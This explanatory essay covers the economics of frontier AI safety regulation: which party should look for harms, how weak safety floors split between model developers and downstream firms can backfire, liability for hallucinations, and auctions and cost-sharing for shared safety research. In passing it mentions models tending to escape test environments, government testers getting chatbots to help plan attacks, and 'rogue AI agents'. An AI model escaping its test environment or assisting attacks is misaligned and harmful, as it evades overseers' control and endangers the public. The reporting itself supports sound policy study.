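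When the possible harm is large, the firm does have reason to fear ignorance, because the regulator will ban an unproven product. If harm is again equally likely to be 0 or 30, and a search costs the regulator 4, society would gain 5 on average from an answer. The regulator's own average gain is only half of 6, or 3, so it bans the product without searching. A fine of 3 on a product that proves harmless (effectively a permit fee) raises that gain to 4.5, which is enough to make the regulator search. But the firm knows this, and it has the same 50% chance of a profit of 1 whether or not it also investigates. It therefore puts everything into development.

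In Figueroa and colleagues' full model, the regulator chooses how hard to look, and it looks exactly hard enough only if the fine equals the firm's whole profit. With that fine, the firm here too gains nothing by proving its product safe, even though the regulator may look and find nothing.

The conflict arises only when the regulator should investigate. If the regulator's search costs 6, a plain ban on unproven products, with a fine below 4, gives the right result, because the firm spends half its resources on investigation for its own sake.

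### How to restore the firm's reason to look

The legislature can get the firm to investigate by weakening the regulator. When the regulator's search costs 4, the legislature could remove its investigation budget, keep the ban on unproven products and hold fines below 4. The firm would then spend half its resources looking for the harm, more than the ideal three-eighths, and society would gain 1.25. With an efficient regulator and an idle firm, society gains only 1. But if the regulator's search costs 3, an efficient regulator alone brings a gain of 2, and weakening it would be a mistake.

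Figueroa and colleagues find a similar pattern when they vary the average harm in a numerical example. The product is worth 2, of which customers get 1. When average harm is between 1.22 and 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 34 to 40 per cent of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rule it spends nothing, because the distortion would outweigh the benefit. From 1.65 upwards, the best rule permits bans without proof and keeps fines below profits, and the firm spends 38 to 46 per cent on investigation. Some of those bans block products whose value exceeds their average harm. When average harm is small, no combination of the three tools gets the firm to investigate.

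A legislature with more tools might do better. It could keep the fine at 3 and the regulator's search at 4, and pay 2 to any firm that brings its product to market with the harm already established. The firm's expected profit becomes (1 − *p*) × (0.5 + 2*p*), which is greatest when *p* is three-eighths, the ideal share. Even with the 30 per cent overhead on taxes from the earlier examples, society would gain about 1.42. However, the payment has to depend on a conclusive finding, or a developer could collect 2 for a thin report that its model is harmless.

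### What competition changes

Figueroa and colleagues also consider two firms competing for the whole market. The winner depends partly on how much each firm spends on development and partly on luck. Each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because it may lose the market to its rival if it diverts resources from development. But two firms are investigating, and in the model a discovery by either one settles the question of harm for both.

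In one example, a monopolist spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation and has a 47.5 per cent chance of finding the harm. When two rivals compete, their spending depends on how much luck affects who wins. If luck matters little, they spend nothing on investigation. With more luck, they spend 18 per cent each, and the chance that at least one finds the harm is 33 per cent. When luck matters most, they spend 31 per cent each and that chance rises to 52 per cent, which is higher than the monopolist's.

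For AI developers, the encouraging half of this result depends on whether their models share the same dangers. Two models may both be able to explain how to make a pathogen more lethal, and a warning about one would then apply to the other. But a tendency to escape from test environments may be unique to one model, and then the public would learn little about it from a rival's safety work.

### How well does the model fit frontier AI?

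Regulators can sometimes examine an AI model before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, does this for leading models with the companies' cooperation. Under the American scheme of June 2026, developers can give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

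Early access does less to solve the incentive problem than one might expect. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the product earns no profit and does no harm while the regulator investigates, so the search after release in their model already works much like a test that delays the launch. A firm that expects the test still gains little by finding out first whether its product is harmful. Early access does reduce the damage done in the meantime, because a real AI model may otherwise reach millions of users before an official has tested it.

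A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A short-staffed agency would then let models through by default, much as the regulator in the small-harm case does, and a developer that expected this would have little reason to establish the harm on its own.

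Discovering a harm after release is less useful when nobody can reverse the release. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't recall the copies. A Bocconi University summary of work by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren treats the cost of reversal as a central factor in whether regulators should approve an activity beforehand or step in afterwards. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, looks for the best mix of experiments before approval and learning afterwards. A limited release under supervision offers some of both.

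Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products such as asbestos and lead paint, which a firm can't easily change once someone discovers the harm, but a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers. In spring 2026, investigators from Congress's Government Accountability Office got four chatbots to give usable help with planning attacks, in under 12 hours of testing each. In response, the companies described how they were strengthening their safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators ran too few trials for statistical significance, and the companies' descriptions aren't evidence that the safeguards work.

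A firm has less to lose from investigating if it can repair its product cheaply. In the small-harm case, suppose that a repair costing 3 removes the harm of 30. A firm that investigates now expects 3.7 instead of 3.6, but it would still prefer the 4 it expects if it doesn't investigate. If an accident would also cost the firm 5, not investigating would be worth only 3.5, and the firm would do better to investigate. So the model probably underestimates how willing developers are to look for harms when they can fix their products cheaply and expect to bear some of the cost of accidents.

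Figueroa and colleagues' model may be too optimistic about disclosure, since it assumes that whatever the firm finds becomes public, while AI developers can keep test results to themselves. Figueroa and colleagues expect concealment to make regulators more suspicious, but can't say whether the firm would then investigate more, to avoid a ban, or less. They also warn that technologies that gain abilities suddenly as they scale may break the condition that gives the model a single equilibrium. Two similar AI developers under the same rule might then behave quite differently.

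### What can public testers afford?

In the worked case, raising the regulator's cost from 1 to 6 moved the firm's proper share from nothing to half. Who should look for harms therefore depends a good deal on the skills and budgets of public testing bodies. *Regulatory Uncertainty and FinTech Innovation* (Campello, Cong and Dietrich, 2025) reports a related result for financial technology, where the pace of innovation depends on the regulator's budget and skill.

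The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify the period. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That unit will investigate harm after it happens, as the regulator does in the model.

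The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

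Developers don't report their safety spending on a common basis, so only rough comparisons are possible. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in CAISSI's yearly budget in about nine hours, and that of Britain's AI Security Institute in about three days. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new British laboratory that will apply AI to biological threats. That is three times the institute's regular annual funding. But wealthy developers don't necessarily work on safety. Figueroa and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that nearly 90 per cent of AI companies do no research into responsible AI.

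Testing is also getting harder to do well. The AI Security Institute spent five months building its most difficult cyberattack test, a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it, so the institute now has to build a harder one (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026)). The institute has also warned that cheap evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to material such as source code and training data (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026)). A public tester without that access has to do more work to get the same answer.

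Figueroa and colleagues suggest that regulators should do most of the work of looking for harms in aerospace, where evaluation methods are well established, and that firms should do most of it on digital platforms, where investigation takes little away from innovation. They recommend sharing the work in gene editing, where it is a heavy burden for both. Frontier AI seems closest to gene editing, because public testers are short of money and skills, and a developer that moves its best researchers to safety may fall behind its rivals.

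A small public budget would be less of a problem if developers had to prove their models safe before selling them, because they would then have a strong reason to look for harms. The three American state laws don't give them that reason, because they let developers release models without approval.

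## How should duties be split between model makers and the firms that build on them?

The firms that build on a developer's model can also make the finished product safer. Suppose a software company builds a tool for hospitals on a general-purpose model. The developer can train the model to flag uncertain answers, and the software company can add medical data, run its own tests and block questions the tool shouldn't answer. If the tool then gives a patient bad advice, it may be hard to tell whether the developer or the software company should have done more.

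The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of joint production in 1982. When several parties work towards one result and divide whatever it earns, each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, so each does too little. Holmström proved that if payments can depend only on the joint result, no way of dividing all the earnings gets everyone to make the efficient effort. An outsider can solve the problem by penalising the whole team when the result falls short.

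A regulator could be that outsider, but in AI the developer finishes its part first and can plan around what the downstream firm will have to do later. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the problem in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model, for the downstream firm's finished product, or for both.
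2. The two firms bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to some level of safety.
4. The downstream firm raises the safety further, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product goes on sale and the firms split the revenue. If either firm has dropped out, both get nothing.

### What the firms do without a floor

In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety. Let the developer add *a* units of it and the downstream firm *b*. Revenue is *r* for each unit, the developer's share of it is *δ*, and the firms' costs are *c*₀*a*² and *c*₁*b*², so each further unit costs more than the last. The profits are:

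- Developer: *δr*(*a* + *b*) − *c*₀*a*²
- Downstream firm: (1 − *δ*)*r*(*a* + *b*) − *c*₁*b*²

The developer adds safety until the cost of a little more, 2*c*₀*a* per unit, equals the *δr* per unit it earns, which happens at *a* = *δr*/(2*c*₀). By the same reasoning, the downstream firm stops at *b* = (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c*₁).

Suppose revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the firms share it equally, and both cost coefficients are 0.5. Each firm then adds 1 unit of safety, so total safety is 2 and each firm earns 1.5 after costs.

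The developer and the downstream firm would both earn more if each added 2 to safety. Safety would then be 4, and each would earn 2. But the downstream firm could promise to add 2 and then add only 1, which would cut its costs by 1.5 and its revenue by only 1. The developer can foresee this, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

### How a safety floor can make a product less safe

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.6, which is below the 2 that the firms already reach. The developer then knows that the downstream firm must deliver 1.6, however unsafe the model is when the firm receives it.

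If the developer adds no safety, the downstream firm has to add all 1.6 units, which costs it 1.28. Its share of the revenue is 1.6, so it still makes a profit of 0.32 and stays in the market. The developer collects 1.6 without spending anything, more than the 1.5 it earned before. Safety falls from 2 to 1.6, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

Adding a floor of 1 for the developer brings safety back to 2. The developer has to add 1, and the downstream firm then adds another 1 because that is profitable. A floor of 0.5 would also work, because the developer would earn 1.475 by merely complying and 1.5 by adding 1. A floor of 0.3 would be too low, because merely complying would earn it about 1.56. This is why Laufer and colleagues, in the June 2025 revision of their paper, warn that backfiring can also happen when both firms have floors. It can't happen when only the developer has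 one.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 4 | 1.17 | 2.83 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

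A strict safety floor that applies only to the downstream firm raises safety. With a floor of 4, however, the developer adds just enough safety to keep the downstream firm from giving up, and takes all the profit. With a floor above 8, no split of the work is profitable for both firms, and the product disappears.

### When does this happen?

In the example, floors between 1.5 and 2 backfire. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by doing its part.

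Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs like these, some floor on the downstream firm backfires whenever both firms share the revenue. The proof uses a floor just below the level the firms reach on their own. If the floor is 1.99, a developer that adds nothing loses 0.01 in revenue and saves 0.5 in costs. A regulator that writes current practice into law, with a small margin for stragglers, would set its floor at about the worst level.

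A wider range of floors backfires when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. If it takes three-quarters, floors between about 1.26 and 2 backfire, but if it takes one-quarter, only those above 1.75 do. Floors can also backfire when the developer has more customers. Without any rules, a developer with three identical downstream firms would contribute 3, and each product would reach a safety level of 4. A floor of 3 on the downstream firms would cut the developer's contribution to about 0.55 and each product's safety level to 3.

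These figures assume fixed revenue shares. If the firms could renegotiate after the regulator announced a floor of 1.6, and chose the share that maximized their combined profit, they would cut the developer's share to just under 40 per cent. The developer would then do better to keep investing, and safety would stay at 2. Floors between about 1.76 and 2 would still lower safety. In Laufer and colleagues' own bargaining example, the floor is 2 per cent below the unregulated level of safety. The developer's share rises from half of the revenue to 88 per cent, and the downstream firm makes no profit.

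Tsoy's model seems to contradict this, because in it a floor on either firm never lowers total investment in safety. The most likely explanation is that the developer in Tsoy's model bargains over its fee after its safety training, so it can charge more for a safer model. If the firms in the example also bargained at that point and split the gains equally through a flat fee, the downstream firm would keep all the revenue from any safety it added, so it would add 2. The developer would still add 1, and a floor of 1.6 would have no effect. So whether a weak floor does damage depends partly on whether customers pay more for a model that makes compliance easier.

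The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in July 2026, and Yildirim (2026) covered it for Gizmodo in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is broader than the result, because weak floors on developers alone don't backfire and very weak floors on downstream firms have no effect.

### Why both firms may want floors

With floors of 2 on the developer and 4 on the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 2 instead of 1.5. The floors make each firm keep the promise it would otherwise break. Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, the regulator can raise the developer's floor slightly above its current safety level, raise the product's floor by twice as much, and leave both firms better off.

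They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. It doesn't explain why a developer would ask for stricter duties on developers alone, as OpenAI did when it urged California to strengthen SB 53. In the example, a floor of 2 on the developer alone cuts the developer's profit from 1.5 to 1 and raises the downstream firm's to 2.5.

Separate floors also require more information. Holmström's outsider only has to see the final result, but a regulator that sets a floor for the developer must measure the model's safety before the downstream firm starts work on it. Officials or verifiers can do this if they can test the original model, but they may not know which tests matter for a hospital tool that nobody has built yet.

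Customers usually pay for performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring still occurs when they pay for both, provided the market alone would produce some investment in each and work on one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. In some of their simulations, a safety floor on the downstream firm alone led the developer to invest only in performance and leave all the safety work to that firm.

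Laufer and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They combine every kind of harm into a single number and take the regulator's floors as given. They also assume that the firms divide revenue by a fixed percentage, and say that other contracts might do better. In their analysis, the downstream firm can only add to the developer's safety work, but they note that fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) can undo some of it, especially when the developer has published the AI model's weights.

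### Who should pay when a model makes something up?

A legislature can also make one of the firms pay for harm and let that firm decide how much safety work to do. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this choice for hallucinations, the plausible but false answers that language models sometimes give. Its model has a developer and an "operator", a professional such as a doctor or lawyer who relies on the system's recommendation.

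The operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery that might harm the patient. The system recommends one of them. Its recommendation is right if it is working from accurate information, and no better than a coin toss if it is hallucinating. The developer can spend money to make the system hallucinate less often, but the operator can't see how much the developer has spent. The operator can pay to check a recommendation, but checking exposes only some hallucinations.

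If the operator, here a doctor, has to pay for harm to the patient, the doctor makes the right decisions about when to check and when to operate, given how reliable the system is. But the developer then spends nothing on reliability, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay extra for it. If the developer has to pay for harm caused by following its system's advice, it invests in reliability, though still less than is ideal, and the doctor has less reason to check. A doctor with a lot of reputation at stake may even check too much or refuse to use the system.

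De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with an operation worth 4 that has a 30 per cent chance of going wrong. If it does, the patient suffers harm of 20 and the doctor suffers a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80 per cent of hallucinations.

Suppose the system is reliable half the time before the developer does any extra work. If the doctor is liable, the doctor checks any advice to operate, and the average combined gain to doctor and developer, after compensating patients, is about 1.12 per case. If the developer is liable, it raises reliability to 63 per cent, but the doctor stops checking, because the operation is worth 4 and the doctor can lose no more than 4. The combined gain is then only about 0.99, so the doctor should be liable.

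Now suppose basic research elsewhere has already made the system reliable 80 per cent of the time, leaving fewer errors for the doctor's checks to catch. Making the doctor liable brings a gain of about 2.04, while making the developer liable raises reliability to 89 per cent and brings a gain of about 2.19. With these numbers, developer liability becomes the better choice once the system's starting reliability reaches about 65 per cent. Above 89 per cent, even a liable doctor would not check, so doctor liability brings no gain.

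The direction of the switch is more useful than the exact point at which it happens. A system may also be mature for one task and not for another. A model could be reliable enough on common infections for its developer to bear the liability, while doctors should still check its output on rare diseases.

De Chiara and colleagues consider whether the law could encourage both investment by the developer and checks by the operator by making the developer liable if the operator checked and the operator liable if it didn't. This rule produces too many checks, since an operator such as a doctor may check only to escape liability. The doctor also has to prove in court that the check took place. And once the system is good enough that nobody checks, the developer is never liable and stops investing. Splitting the damages between the two gives both the right incentives, but weaker ones.

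De Chiara and colleagues find that if operators could see how reliable a system is, making them liable would lead to the best checks and also the best investment by the developer, because the developer could charge for its improvements. This strengthens the case for duties such as the AI Act's requirement that developers tell downstream firms what their models can and can't do, though such duties would help only if the firms could trust what they were told.

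The model also produces a milder effect similar to backfiring. When operators get better at catching hallucinations, a liable developer may cut its spending on reliability too far because it expects them to catch its mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues assume that there is a single developer and that both parties can pay for any harm in full. The second assumption is reasonable for a failed operation but much less so for a catastrophe.

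### The EU's rule for modified models

Under the EU AI Act, a downstream firm that changes a general-purpose model enough takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a firm would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁵ on its changes. The basic duties cover only the changes, so the firm would document its own new training data but not the developer's. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the safety duties for its version.

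Fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so few downstream firms will cross this threshold. In practice, the rules for general-purpose models set a minimum safety standard only for the developer, as do the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Laufer and colleagues' result suggests that such rules won't backfire, but that downstream firms will add only as much safety as their customers pay for.

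The larger weakness of the one-third threshold is that it is based on how much computing power a firm uses to modify a model, not on how dangerous the modified model is. A firm may need very little computing power to remove a model's safeguards, and if it stays below the threshold, it doesn't take on the developer's duties for the result.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants. When those rules take effect, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model will have its own duties, and its suppliers will generally have to agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. Both the developer and the downstream firm will then have duties, which is the best arrangement in Laufer and colleagues' model.

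However, the two sets of duties may cover different harms. The developer's safety duties mainly concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, while the hiring company's concern harms such as discrimination. A developer could meet all its duties on weapons and still leave all the work of preventing discrimination to the hiring company. On discrimination, the law would then set a minimum standard for the hiring company alone, and a weak standard could backfire.

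### Contracts that move the liability

The two firms can also rearrange duties in their contract. De Chiara and colleagues note that some developers state that their models make mistakes and urge users to verify the answers, which may relieve the developers of some legal responsibility. A developer could also require its customers to reimburse it for any damages it pays. This would shift liability back to the operator and remove the developer's reason to invest. In the medical example, that shift improves the outcome if the system starts out 50 per cent reliable but worsens it if the system starts out 80 per cent reliable.

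A developer with a mature product might therefore choose to keep the liability, because customers know that having to pay for mistakes gives it a reason to prevent them. Microsoft did something like this in 2023, when it promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI tools produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that the promise could attract customers and commit Microsoft to work harder at avoiding infringement.

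The law limits what firms can settle by contract. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems sold after 9 December 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was at fault. De Chiara and colleagues point out that producers can't limit this liability by contract. Two firms may still be able to agree on which of them ultimately pays.

Such an agreement is worth only what the firm that signs it can pay. Suppose a start-up with assets of 2 agrees to cover harm of 20. If the injured person can still sue the developer, the developer recovers 2 from the start-up and bears the other 18, so it still has most of its incentive to make the model safer. If a disclaimer blocks that claim, the injured person bears the 18 and neither firm has much incentive to prevent the harm. De Chiara and colleagues accept that when one party is judgment-proof, the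 best allocation of liability changes and regulators may have to set safety requirements in advance.

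## Can shared safety work be divided among rivals who hide their costs?

Some safety work is useful to every developer, such as a common test suite for dangerous biological knowledge or research on stopping users from persuading a model to ignore its safeguards. Rivals can copy the results at little cost, so it would be wasteful for each to do the work separately. Someone has to decide whether the work is worth doing, which developer should do it and who should pay. The developers know their own costs and benefits best, but each has a reason to misstate them.

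### Choosing who does the work

Suppose a regulator wants one test suite, which would cost 2 for developer A to build, 5 for developer B and 9 for developer C. Each developer knows only its own cost. If the regulator assigns the job to the developer that reports the lowest cost, without paying for it, all three will claim high costs. If it pays the lowest bidder its bid, A will try to guess B's bid and ask for slightly less. If A guesses too high, B gets the job, and the suite costs 3 more to build than necessary.

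A second-price reverse auction avoids the guessing. Each developer submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder does the work, and the regulator pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three bid honestly, A does the work and receives 5. None of them could do better with another bid:

- If A bids anything below 5, it still wins and still receives 5. If it bids more than 5, it loses the job and a profit of 3.
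- If B bids more than 5, it still loses. To win, it would have to bid less than 2, and it would then receive 2 for work that costs it 5.
- C is in the same position as B, with more to lose.

A developer's bid affects whether it wins, but the amount it receives depends on someone else's bid. Bidding its true cost is therefore its best choice whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy.

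The regulator pays 5 for work that costs 2, and it could pay even more if the bidders collude. If A persuades B to bid 9, A receives 9 and can share the extra 4 with B. Collusion is a danger in an industry with few leading companies. The auction also rewards low cost, and a developer may have low costs because it plans to do the work badly or to write tests that its own model passes. The regulator can guard against this more easily when it is buying a test suite, which outsiders can run and criticise, than when it is buying open-ended research.

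Honest bidding also depends on who pays A's fee. If B and C each had to pay half of the fee, B could bid 3 instead of 5 and cut its share from 2.5 to 1.5.

### Deciding whether the work is worth doing

Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no procedure could get people to reveal what a shared good is worth to them, because each person would understate its value and let the others pay. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed in the early 1970s that some payment rules make honesty a dominant strategy. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961, so economists call the payments under these rules Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments.

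Suppose two developers each value a test suite at 4, and it costs 6. The rule has three steps:

1. Each developer reports what the work is worth to it.
2. The work goes ahead if the reports add up to at least the cost.
3. Each developer then pays the cost minus the other's report, or nothing if the other's report already covers the cost.

Here each pays 6 − 4 = 2 and gains 2. A developer can't get the work for less by reporting 1, because the total would fall to 5, the work would stop, and the developer would lose its gain of 2. A developer that values the work at 1 has no reason to claim 4, because it would pay 2 for something worth 1.

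The two payments raise only 4, so 2 of the cost is unfunded. The rule keeps a developer honest by giving it a profit equal to the whole net benefit of the work, which is 8 − 6 = 2. But it gives that profit to both developers, and the work produces it only once. An outsider has to supply the other 2. The shortfall grows as the work becomes more valuable:

| Value to each developer | Each pays | Total raised | Unfunded |
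|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Having more developers can also make the problem worse. If four developers each value the same work at 2, the total value is still 8, but any three developers' reports add up to 6, so nobody pays anything.

The regulator could add a flat charge of 1 per developer without affecting their honesty. That would close the gap when both values are 4, but raise too little when they are 5 and too much when they are 3. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, sharing surplus money among the participants destroys their reason to be honest, while throwing it away is wasteful.

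Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the efficient outcome and always collect exactly what the work costs. Their result applies when the parties value money at a constant rate and the rule-maker can't rule out any pattern of values in advance. A rule can still achieve the first two goals if a treasury covers any shortfall and keeps any surplus.

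### Balancing the budget when nobody can opt out

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found in 1979 that the budget can balance if honesty only has to be each party's best strategy on average, given what it believes about the others. Suppose the test suite still costs 6, but each developer values it at either 6 or 1, with equal probability. The work is worth doing unless both developers value it at 1.

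Each developer first pays half the cost, which is 3. Each then pays the other the average net benefit it gets from the other's report. If a developer reports 6, the work is certain to go ahead, and the other gains 3 or loses 2, for an average gain of 0.5. If a developer reports 1, the work goes ahead only if the other reports 6, so the other's average gain is 1.5.

If both report 6, these transfers cancel and each pays 3. If one reports 6 and the other 1, they pay 4 and 2. If both report 1, there is no work and no payment. The payments always add up to the cost, and honesty is best on average:

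| True value | Average gain from reporting 6 | Average gain from reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

But a developer that values the work at 1 loses 0.5 on average even when it is honest, so it would rather not take part. Cutting its payment from 2 to 1 would make it willing to take part, but the other developer would then have to pay 5 and would do better by also claiming a value of 1. In this example, no voluntary rule that keeps the developers honest can collect more than 4 on average, while the work costs 4.5 on average.

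Before the developers learn their own values, each expects to gain 1 from the scheme and would gladly sign a binding agreement. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, notes that such schemes are attractive before the parties know their own values, but not to everyone afterwards. A legislature that wants developers to consent to a joint research fund should therefore ask them before they know who will need the research most.

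Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied another early commitment, in which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large future profit. In their model, firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases and rarely want to withdraw, even after they learn each other's capabilities. But a promise to donate profits that may never arrive is easier to make than a payment due now.

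The scheme also relies on the regulator knowing what the developers believe. If a developer that values the work at 6 thinks its rival is 75% likely to do so too, it expects a payoff of 2.75 from reporting honestly and 3 from claiming a value of 1. It could reasonably believe this if a newly discovered attack worked on everyone's models. Hellwig shows that the regulator can adjust the payments to allow for a common shock like this and still balance the budget, but only if it knows how likely the shock is and how it affects the developers' values.

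### What voluntary deals can achieve

Developers might also buy safety work from each other without a regulator. Suppose developer A can build a safeguard that developer B needs. A's cost and B's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and neither developer knows the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rule can bring about every worthwhile deal in this case without outside money.

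Their theorem assumes that the two figures are independent, that their ranges overlap and have no gaps, that both parties care only about average gains, and that either can walk away once it knows its own figure. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the result holds because a rule has to leave each party a profit to keep it honest, and the deal doesn't produce enough to cover both profits.

Under one simple rule, both companies name a price at the same time, and if B offers at least what A asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. This leads A to ask for more than its cost and B to offer less than its value. If A's cost is 6 and B's value is 7.5, A does best to ask for 7 and B to offer 6, so the deal fails even though it would have produced a gain of 1.5. In equilibrium, they trade only if B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 3. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail,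 but these are the deals with the smallest gains, so the companies lose only 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, without a subsidy, no voluntary rule does better on average in this case. Making every worthwhile deal happen would take an average subsidy of 2, as much as the deals are worth on average.

The assumption about gaps matters because if A's cost could only be 1 or 4 and B's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile deal. A regulator that knows costs fall into separate clusters may therefore not need an elaborate procedure.

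Large groups do much worse when everyone has to agree. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered groups whose members independently value a project and know only their own valuation. Under mild further conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows.

Suppose shared research costs 1.5 per firm, and each firm values it at either 1 or 3, with equal probability. In a large group the average value is almost certainly close to 2, so the research is worth doing. But one firm's report of its value hardly changes the group's decision, so a firm that values the research at 3 can claim 1 and still expect to get it. The group can't charge a firm much more than 1 without giving it a reason to lie or leave, and payments of about 1 don't cover the cost of 1.5.

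When firms can't opt out, the effect of group size reverses. Hellwig finds that the budget gaps under honest reporting then become small in large groups. With an unlimited number of participants, equal cost shares work. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so Mailath and Postlewaite's result threatens a deal among them less than one that needs every downstream firm's consent.

Some historical evidence supports this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimous consent. It suggests this may partly explain why farm productivity grew faster in England between 1600 and 1800, though the two countries differed in many other ways.

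### What relocation does to a compulsory scheme

A country can make its developers pay for shared research, but a developer may be able to move abroad. The less a developer would lose by moving, the less compulsory the scheme is.

In the example with values of 6 and 1, suppose the two developers pay 4.5 and 1.5 when their reports differ. The developer with the high value still does as well by reporting honestly as by lying, but the other expects to lose 0.25. The scheme therefore works if leaving it would cost that developer at least 0.25. If leaving would cost less, taxpayers have to cover part of the bill, or the regulator has to give up some worthwhile work.

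A law can discourage developers from leaving by applying to every developer that sells in a market, as the EU AI Act does. A developer then can't escape the law by moving its headquarters unless it also gives up its customers in that market. This works better for large markets than for small ones.

Published research also weakens the incentive to stay, because a developer that leaves can still use it. Developers could strengthen that incentive by sharing their results only with those who contribute. But a developer outside the group might then release a more dangerous model because it lacked a safeguard that already existed.

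### Tradable duties in pollution control

Pollution regulators also face hidden costs, and many let firms trade their duties by buying and selling licences to emit. A firm that can cut its emissions cheaply cuts more than its share and sells its spare licences to a firm that can't. This puts the work where it costs least, but the regulator still needs to know the firms' costs to decide how many licences to issue.

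In 1977, Evan Kwerel proposed a way to get firms to report their costs honestly. The regulator asks firms about their costs, then uses the answers to set both the number of pollution licences it issues and the price at which it promises to buy back unused ones. Suppose the best outcome is 5 licences at a price of 5. Each licence above 5 raises the harm from the last unit of pollution by 1 and lowers what that unit saves the firms by 1.

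If the firms exaggerate their costs by 2, the regulator issues 6 licences but pays 6 for each unused one, so nobody will sell a licence for less than 6. If they understate their costs by 2, it issues only 4, and the shortage also drives the price up to 6. Firms that have to buy all their licences therefore pay the lowest price by reporting their costs truthfully.

This works only in a competitive market. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2008) shows that if the regulator gives licences away, firms will exaggerate how many they need as much as they can and sell the surplus back. An ordinary auction may not help, because large bidders can keep the price low by asking for fewer licences than they want.

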